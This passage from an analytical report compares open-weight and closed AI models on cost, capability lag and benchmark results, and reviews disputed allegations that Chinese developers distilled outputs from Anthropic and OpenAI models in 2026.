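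Rents for B300s vary widely. On 28 November the going rate was $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, eight would cost $2,083 a day, or about $760,000 a year. Runpod's cheaper service comes to $1,332 a day. On inference.sh's *nvidia b300*, a price-comparison page, whole servers range from $1,632 to $2,470 a day. A company that already owns its chips may pay far less, since SemiAnalysis estimates that a B300 costs $2.26 to $3.00 an hour.

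The rent on a server is the same whether it is busy or idle. Suppose, for illustration, that it generates 5,000 tokens a second for all its users combined. That is 432 million tokens a day, at $4.82 per million. With a tenth of the traffic, each token costs ten times as much. A single firm whose staff work only during the day can't keep its servers full the way a hosting company can with requests from thousands of customers.

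Speed also depends on engineering. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated Kimi K3 on 192 combinations of server layout, network and method of dividing the work. On average, communication between chips took up 89 per cent of the time. The slowest combination took about 16 times as long as the fastest.

Running a model oneself became less attractive on cost alone during 2026, because chip rents rose while the price of hosted tokens fell, as Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. From October to November, the average token price fell by 39 per cent while chip rents rose, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). That average gives more weight to heavily used models, so part of the fall may come from customers switching to cheaper ones.

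Developers can choose a smaller model instead. Mozilla found that the best model that could run on one server scored ten points below the overall leader on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best that could run on a single chip scored 23 points below.

### What the download leaves out

In Nvidia's listing of Kimi K3, the entries for the amount of training text and how Moonshot collected and labelled it all read "Undisclosed". Outsiders therefore can't tell, for example, whether the model does well on a test because its training data included the questions.

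The full training code is usually missing too. Standard software can run a model, but training one efficiently across thousands of chips takes a lot of tuning. For example, the Olmo-core paper reports that doing the arithmetic at 8 bits makes each calculation faster, but converting the numbers back and forth adds overhead equal to 3 to 10 per cent of the original computing time, depending on which parts of the model use the lower precision. The team reduced this overhead by merging steps so that the chip didn't have to write out large intermediate results and read them back.

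During training, developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, but most release only the final weights. Earlier checkpoints let researchers see when a skill first appeared, and let developers continue training from a point before post-training shaped the model's behavior. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of its Pythia models, which is one reason researchers still use these small, old models. For Kimi K3, even the final weights are incomplete. The download contains the rounded 4-bit values but no high-precision master copy, so anyone who continues the training has to start from the rounded values.

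The biggest limitation of downloaded weights is that they don't give a developer the ability to make the next model. A developer that adapts Kimi K3 inherits its size, its vocabulary and the gaps in its training data. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, anyone who had fine-tuned K3 had to choose between keeping an older model and repeating the fine-tuning on the new one, because an adapter fits only the weights it was trained with. Adapting a model also teaches a developer little about how to choose a data mixture for pretraining or recover a large training run that becomes unstable.

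The difference between adapting a model and building one is smaller in post-training. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by post-training K3, and in principle anyone who had downloaded K3 could have done something similar, given the chips and their own large collection of training tasks. A developer can gain real experience this way, and its improved model may beat the original in the developer's own field, but it would still depend on someone else for the next base model.

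### How many developers build on other people's weights

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most detailed count of downloads, covering about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026 people had downloaded these models 2.04 billion times, six times the total a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama for 476 million.

Lambert and Brand also count derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting another model. On Hugging Face, a tag on each derivative names its parent model. They include derivatives that have a parent on their list and more than five downloads, excluding copies merely repackaged to run on personal computers. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44 per cent to 11 per cent.

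The number of derivatives depends on the definition. Intelligibberish's *Open Source AI Wins* (2026), summarising a Hugging Face report, gives Qwen more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 on a looser count that includes tags. theCUBE Research found that people added 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026, or about 40,000 in all. Many of these are probably experiments that hardly anyone uses, since a model needs only six downloads to enter Lambert and Brand's count. Even with that filter, spam distorted their figures for June 2024.

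Some derivatives are widely used. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model built on Qwen had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, almost exactly as many as R1. Another DeepSeek model, built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, had 4.6 million. DeepSeek was training its own large models at the time, so even a developer that can build from scratch may find it cheaper to start from a rival's weights when it wants a small model.

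People tend to adapt small models and use large ones as they are. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. DeepSeek's large models have far fewer derivatives than Qwen, but in June 2025 they generated up to 76 per cent of the tokens from leading open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Download counts exclude most of this use, and they overstate the use of small models because automated software tests download them repeatedly.

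In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint about open models was the cost of computing, which 27 per cent mentioned, while 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough. Developers who gave up on open models mentioned cost about as often as those who stayed, but were more likely to mention the work of running them.

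## How far behind the closed frontier are open-weight models?

In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier on one broad index. Other estimates from 2026 range from four to ten months. The estimates differ because researchers use different tests, measure the lag from different starting points and treat near-ties differently.

### Score gaps and time lags

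The simplest comparison is between scores on a single date. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 was 31 points ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index that Raschka uses. Few readers know how large a difference 31 points is, so most researchers convert it into a capability lag, which is the number of days since the release of the first closed model that reached the open model's score.

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo matched Claude Fable 5, which dates from 9 June. Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December and 177 days behind two days later.

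A new closed model widens the score gap at once but doesn't change the lag of an open model that is already out. That lag grows by one day every day until a better open model is released, and then it drops. Lags measured at release are therefore low points, and they understate the average lag. Kimi K3, for example, was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. If no other open-weight model overtook it before K3.1 Pro, the lag had grown to 194 days by 3 November and averaged nearly five months over the period.

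The lag also depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot sold access to K3 from 16 July, 11 days before anyone could download it. For customers who only needed hosted access, K3 was 84 days behind at launch.

### The main estimates

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 index points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026 it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points. To get the later figures, it took the best open-weight model available on each day, worked out how long ago the frontier had been at that level, and averaged the results. The estimate therefore includes periods when the lag was growing as well as its low points.

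The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. Its method comes from school examinations, where statisticians estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

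p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's ability scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model Zhipu (Z.ai) released in June. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed like GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity, it performed like Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

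CAISI has a stake in the comparison, since its parent agency, NIST, describes the centre's work as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. But its cybersecurity result for GLM-5.2 agrees with one from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave models 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks to attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and just under seven months behind on the simulated networks. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has fewer networks than tasks.

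Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The estimate is based on data from METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If a closed model has a horizon of 12 hours, an open one has about seven.

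Two later findings concern particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test in which open-weight models were about seven months behind at judging from photographs how far someone had got with assembling furniture. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 on a cybersecurity version of the Epoch index.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag | Uncertainty |
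|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Broad index, average since January 2023 | 3 months | An average over nearly three years |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Broad index, average for January to May | 4 months | 6 months if near-ties don't count |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | 8 months | Ability score ± 28 points |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 overall | 6 months | Matched to the nearest closed model |
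| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking | 4 to 7 months | Few simulated networks |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months | A simplified calculation |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | 7 months | Three pieces of furniture |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | One skill |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a broad index | 3 months | 2 months at release |

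### Why 8 points came to four months

Epoch AI's figures for early 2026, 8 points and four months, look inconsistent at first. Epoch reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that rate, a rise of 8 points takes nearly seven months. Epoch also compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

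Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch AI treats near-ties. Every index score is an estimate, so Epoch repeatedly draws random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates all the scores for each sample. If the open model beats an older closed model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having caught up, even if its index score is lower.

The measured lag can depend heavily on whether models with close scores count as level. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the end of May, scored 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5 on 18 November 2025, which gives a lag of 191 days on 28 May. If K2.6 counted as level with Gemini 3 Pro and with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 in December, the lag would be only 112 days, measured from 5 February, when GPT-5.3 Codex raised the frontier again.

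Without the allowance for near-ties, Epoch's average rises from four months to six. The remaining difference from seven months is small, and a straight trend line only approximates a frontier that moves in jumps. Four months is best read as a low estimate, because it is the age of the newest frontier model that an open one might plausibly equal. Six months is the better single figure for that period.

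Epoch's scores also change as it adds results. In May, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 7.8 points higher than K2.6. By September the difference was 10.7 points, though neither model had changed. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for the average gap, 7 to 11 points, already allowed for errors of about that size.

### How the choice of tests changes the answer

In DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro performed roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was eight months behind the closed frontier. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, ran the downloaded weights on chips it rented, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public test to rule out a faulty set-up.

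| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles, public) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

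Developers can tune a model to a public test by training it on similar tasks or by letting the questions slip into its training data. Epoch thinks open-weight developers plausibly do this more, so its index, which relies on public tests, may understate the gap. DeepSeek's models are not the only ones that lag further on private tests. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open models trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months on the private ones and 4 to 6 months on the public ones.

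Tuning can't be the whole explanation. The hacking puzzles in CAISI's set are public, and DeepSeek's model did badly on them too. The mathematics test is so easy for current models that it could hardly show a large gap. The largest gaps are on tests that require long chains of actions or unfamiliar reasoning, and open models may be weakest at these.

Private tests have their own biases. An evaluator can run an open model on its own machines, but to test a closed model it usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. This makes the questions less private and could inflate closed models' scores. Evaluators may also get less out of open models than a skilled user would. AISI made no special effort to tune its set-up for open models and thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower when CAISI left out a prompt that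 Zhipu recommends.

GLM-5.3 is a more recent case of a developer's results looking better than an outsider's. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to the developer's figures reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Barry put the same model six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Both results can be right, because CyberGym covers one part of hacking and Barry's index covers several.

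Kimi K3's performance varied just as much from skill to skill. Developers ranked it first in a blind comparison of websites built by different models, and it scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mozilla puts it 92 Elo points behind Fable 5 in professional knowledge work. By the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 per cent of the time.

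K3 was much further behind at breaking into computers. The two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages inside the Chrome browser. The best models turned about 20 of them into exploits that let an attacker run any code, while K3 did not manage this with any of them.

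Two broad indices can differ by months on how far a single model lags. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 matched a closed model from 130 days earlier. On Epoch's index, the first closed model to reach R1's score was the December version of o1, released only 34 days before R1. A third set of tests, from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a longer lag than either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that R1 still fell well short of OpenAI's first reasoning model on these tests. Open models matched that model only in May 2025, with DeepSeek's update to R1, eight and a half months after OpenAI released it.

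### Stronger models that laboratories have not released

All these lags start from the date a closed model became available, but a laboratory may have had the model for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also put the delay between Anthropic's Mythos and the public release of Fable 5 at 114 days, if Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026.

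Developers of open models take time to release their work too, so the lag between laboratories is

laboratory lag = public lag + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

Ergo came out 175 days after Fable 5. Suppose that Mythos was already as capable in February as Fable 5 was in June, 114 days later, and that Amazon held Ergo for an illustrative 60 days after training it. The laboratory lag would then be 175 + 114 − 60 = 229 days. If both companies had waited equally long before release, the laboratory lag would equal the public lag of 175 days.

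Some unreleased models have been far ahead of anything on sale. CAISI's July report included Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on general sale. It earned 57 per cent of the available marks on a test of building working exploits, against 41 for GPT-5.5, 38 for Opus 4.8 and 21 for GLM-5.2. CAISI tested the American models with their external safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores.

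Delays in releasing closed models can make open models appear to catch up when they have not improved. If a closed developer holds a model back for three extra months, an open model that later matches it will look three months closer. Axios reported in August that some American laboratories were slowing releases because of security risks. Zhipu first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, and delaying an open release in this way lengthens the measured lag.

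Which lag matters depends on the decision. A company choosing between products needs to know how far open-weight models are behind released closed models, because it can't buy an unreleased one. A government that wants to know how soon others could match what a leading laboratory already has needs to know how far open-weight models are behind the laboratory's best model, released or not. Outsiders can only guess at that lag.

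### Are open models catching up?

When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The article cited K3's first place in website coding and contrasted it with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Cloutier and colleagues argue more carefully for convergence. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and choose separate tests for each. In each era, a closed laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out how it was done and close the gap, partly through distillation.

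One analysis finds that the time open models take to match the first closed model of an era has roughly halved with each new era. It took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the era of agents, which the analysis dates from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months.

That trend rests on only three eras and depends on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the tests used for the latest era, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the time had halved from the previous era, it would have been about four and a quarter months.

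Closed developers have also sped up. The average interval between their leading releases fell from 120 days in the reasoning era to 51 days in the era of agents. So although open models caught Opus 4.5 sooner than they had caught the first reasoning model, doing so took nearly three release intervals, up from about two.

Epoch AI's index allows a different check because it uses one scale throughout. The table below lists selected open-weight models that led their field when their weights were released. It uses the scores Epoch published in September 2026 and makes no allowance for near-ties.

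| Open-weight model | Weights released | Score | Best closed score that day | Gap | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 129.0 | 130.0 | 1.0 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 | 142.7 | 9.6 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 | 34 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | 147.5 | 2.7 | 100 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | 150.3 | 4.2 | 204 |
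| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 155.1 | 6.9 | 173 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 158.6 | 7.6 | 153 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | 162.5 | 10.5 | 210 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 | 144 |

In these figures, the gap narrows and widens rather than closing steadily. Open models were closest in July 2024 and January 2025, fell back for a year and a half, and then recovered about half of the lost ground with Kimi K3. The 17 benchmarks from spring 2026 had already shown open models falling behind since R1, on both public and private tests. The gap's jump to 9.6 points after o1 and the quick recovery with R1 do fit the cycles that Cloutier and colleagues describe.

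The estimate in each row of the table is uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the closed models' scores are held fixed, K3 would be 95 days behind at the top of that range and 228 days behind at the bottom. A change of a month or two between releases could easily be noise.

Since September, the evidence has leaned towards open models catching up. On Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 405B lagged by 71 days at release, R1 by 130, K3 by 95 and K3.1 Pro by 64. Ergo lagged by 175 days, so the recent short lags reflect one Chinese developer more than open models in general. In hacking, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that April.

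Mozilla's fit also points to convergence. The length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But that projection extends a rough fit well beyond its data, and the fit is hard to reconcile with Epoch's index, which shows the gap widening over much of the same period.

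No open-weight model has led the Epoch index since the start of 2024, although Llama 3.1 405B came within the margin of error of the leader. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model when it was released in November 2025 but trailed the leading American models. It reached similar conclusions about DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

On narrower sets of tests, the open-weight model K3 has already beaten the closed model Fable 5, both at building websites and on Cloutier and colleagues' combined tests for agents. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it and partly because they don't think benchmarks capture real work well.

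## How much do followers depend on the outputs of closed models?

Followers can shorten their lag by training on closed models' answers as well as by using published methods. American officials and companies say that Chinese developers trained on such answers on a very large scale in 2026, in breach of the providers' terms. The Chinese developer Moonshot and the Chinese government reject the accusation. None of the accusers has published an estimate of how much weaker the Chinese models would be without those answers.

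### How copied answers teach a model

To distil a closed model (the teacher), a developer sends it a set of tasks, saves its answers and uses supervised fine-tuning to train another model (the student) to predict those answers token by token.

Training on a strong teacher's solutions saves compute because the teacher succeeds more often than the student. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning samples its answers in groups of 16, more than 98 per cent of the groups contain no correct answer, and the student learns nothing from them. A teacher that solves the problem half the time needs two attempts on average to produce a correct solution. After learning from such solutions, the student may succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

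The follower also saves on data and experiments. It needs fewer specialists to write solutions, and the teacher's answers already reflect what the leader learned by trial and error about data and rewards. The follower can also use the teacher for other work. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Zhipu had Claude write training tasks, filter data and judge the outputs of Zhipu's own models. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure and advance its architecture research. Alibaba's use was engineering help rather than distillation, but losing such help would probably slow a developer down too.

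### What the answers leave out

Copied answers cover only the tasks the follower thought to ask about and reveal much less than the teacher's weights would. If the teacher gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the answer shows only the word the teacher picked. To estimate the 0.55 to within about 5 percentage points, the follower would need roughly 100 answers that reach the same point. Providers also hide or shorten the model's reasoning, which is often the most useful part for training.

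Mistakes also compound over long tasks. A student that makes a mistake it can't recover from at 1 per cent of steps will finish a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. The teacher's answers may not show it how to recover, because the teacher rarely made those mistakes.

In Alibaba's tests on its Qwen3 models, a student trained only on a stronger model's answers solved 55.0 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems. With on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own attempts, the student solved 74.4 per cent, using about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning needed. A follower usually can't see a closed model's probabilities, as Alibaba could with its own teacher, but it can ask the model to grade the student's answers. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

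A student model's size and pretraining limit what it can learn from its teacher, and it is unlikely to surpass the teacher through imitation alone. It also doesn't acquire all of the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic says that those against misuse of Claude do not carry over to models distilled from it.

### Permitted and forbidden uses

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They can also distil an open-weight model if its licence allows it. Closed-model providers generally forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Anthropic also does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It calls distillation illicit when a developer runs a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without permission.

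Breaking a provider's terms is not necessarily theft. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that several experts made this point in July 2026, noting that a model's output is not copyrighted. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

Huxiu's commentary *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* ("The founders of China's large models are politically foolish", 2026) argues that Anthropic has put three separate complaints under one label: breach of contract, fraud with fake accounts, and forwarding users' requests without their knowledge. It says Anthropic wants American law to treat training on model outputs as an offence in itself, when it would otherwise be a commercial dispute.

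### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported

Computer Weekly reports that OpenAI told US lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work. Google counted more than 100,000 requests in a single campaign to copy Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

Anthropic's February figures were much larger. It said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: roughly 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations.

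Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic wrote to two senators in June about Alibaba, alleging 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

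Anthropic's September report gave new totals for five developers. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
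| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The number of exchanges can differ from the number of training examples. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's replies and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Only Anthropic can see the full logs behind these counts, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

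Even so, the volumes would be large enough to matter for fine-tuning. Moonshot's alleged 23 million exchanges are about 29 times the 800,000 or so examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. They would add little to pretraining, though, because at an assumed 5,000 tokens each they come to 115 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

American security agencies have repeated the charge. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* describes an advisory of 8 September that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies said the campaigns had begun by late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. They also called distillation a legitimate technique.

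### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the model's abilities set off a fall in American technology shares, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", and said it had done so to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property".

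Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened Moonshot with financial sanctions and addition to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which could cut the company off from American chips, software and cloud services. Bessent said the government supported open-source AI but that openness did not entitle anyone to steal American intellectual property (DW, 2026).

Kratsios described what Moonshot had allegedly done but did not publish the information behind the charge. Asked that week whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

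Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's performance came from original improvements to its architecture. Moonshot employee Randy Xian mocked the accusation on X, pointing out that Fable had gone public on 1 July: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS."

Xian's dates leave out Fable 5's first release, on 9 June. *Anthropic Races To Defuse Trump’s Fable 5 U.S. Export Curbs* (2026) recounts that the American government barred foreign users from the model later that week. The model returned on 1 July. K3 went on sale 37 days after Fable 5's first release, which is far too short a time to pretrain a model of K3's size, but a developer can add new examples to post-training within weeks. Heavy reliance on Fable is therefore unlikely, though K3's developer could have made some use of it.

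China's Ministry of Commerce also pointed to the short interval between the releases. In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing" and amount to a double standard. The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Some have trained on Chinese models' outputs, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot had released that model's weights for others to use. The ministry has not changed its position since. In September, Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) again cited its view that the charges had no basis in fact or law.

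Anthropic's September report supports only part of what Kratsios said. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of training on Claude's reasoning, and the 23 million exchanges took place in the months around K3's launch. But in the one ten-day sample that Anthropic breaks down by model, the vast majority of nearly 300,000 requests went to Opus, a less capable model than Fable. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the Fable case it describes is Zhipu's. Moonshot may have obtained Fable's answers without Anthropic detecting it, but the public evidence is much stronger for the claim that Moonshot distilled Claude than for the claim that it distilled Fable.

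OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September. It said it had seen 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had stopped the activity by 28 July, when the number of users had reached 15,000. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this attribution and declined to share more, citing security. The activity peaked a week after K3 went on sale, so it could have helped K3.1 Pro but can't have helped K3 much.

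### How large is the effect?

Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese laboratories' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In September it said its own research had found large gains from fewer exchanges than the extraction campaigns had collected, but it gave no figures.

DeepSeek's published experiments give a better idea of how much distillation helps. A small Qwen model trained on examples from the much larger R1 scored about 26 points higher on AIME problems than it did when trained with reinforcement learning alone. But the full-sized R1-Zero scored higher still without training on worked examples of reasoning. A large model near the frontier probably gains less from distillation than a small one, although distillation may still save a good deal of money.

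Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1 without using the outputs of other companies' models, but it needed far more chips than DeepSeek had. Such outputs can partly replace chips and skilled labour, and Chinese developers are short of chips.

Distillation can't explain the Chinese developers' published inventions. Claude's answers don't contain a design for Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot published months before Fable 5 existed. The training efficiency gain that Moonshot claims for K3 mostly affects the cost of building the model. K3's skill at particular tasks depends more on post-training, where copied answers would help most. Both Moonshot's original architecture and the alleged distillation could therefore have contributed to K3.

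K3 is strong at programming and weak at hacking, which suggests that Moonshot may have copied from Claude. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot in February of targeting Claude's coding and tool use. But training for the work that customers pay for would produce the same pattern.

Dependence can be tested more directly by looking at what happens when providers tighten their safeguards. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by 26 November. An unnamed person familiar with the matter partly attributed the delay to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Zhipu had been counting on closed models' outputs for a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. The person also expected new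 chip restrictions to delay the launch further.

This is one person's account of a partial cause, and Zhipu is still releasing models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three to four times its size. Moonshot's record contrasts with GLM-5.5. K3.1 Pro came out after the summer's countermeasures, yet its lag at release was about a month shorter than K3's. But Moonshot could have collected useful answers before the safeguards tightened, so the next few releases will be better evidence.

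The evidence so far suggests that distillation makes catching up cheaper and somewhat faster, and that the leading Chinese developers could continue without it, though more slowly. Huxiu's commentary reaches a similar view from the Chinese side. It says ByteDance forbids distillation because its troubles with TikTok taught it caution, but warns that a blanket ban would remove one way to catch up.

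### How quickly a provider can narrow this route

A provider of hosted access can immediately close accounts, block requests, ask customers to prove who they are and show less of the model's reasoning. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training. OpenAI says it has tightened sign-up, fixed the flaw behind July's activity and shared information with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. When providers show less reasoning, honest customers also see less of how the model reached its answer.

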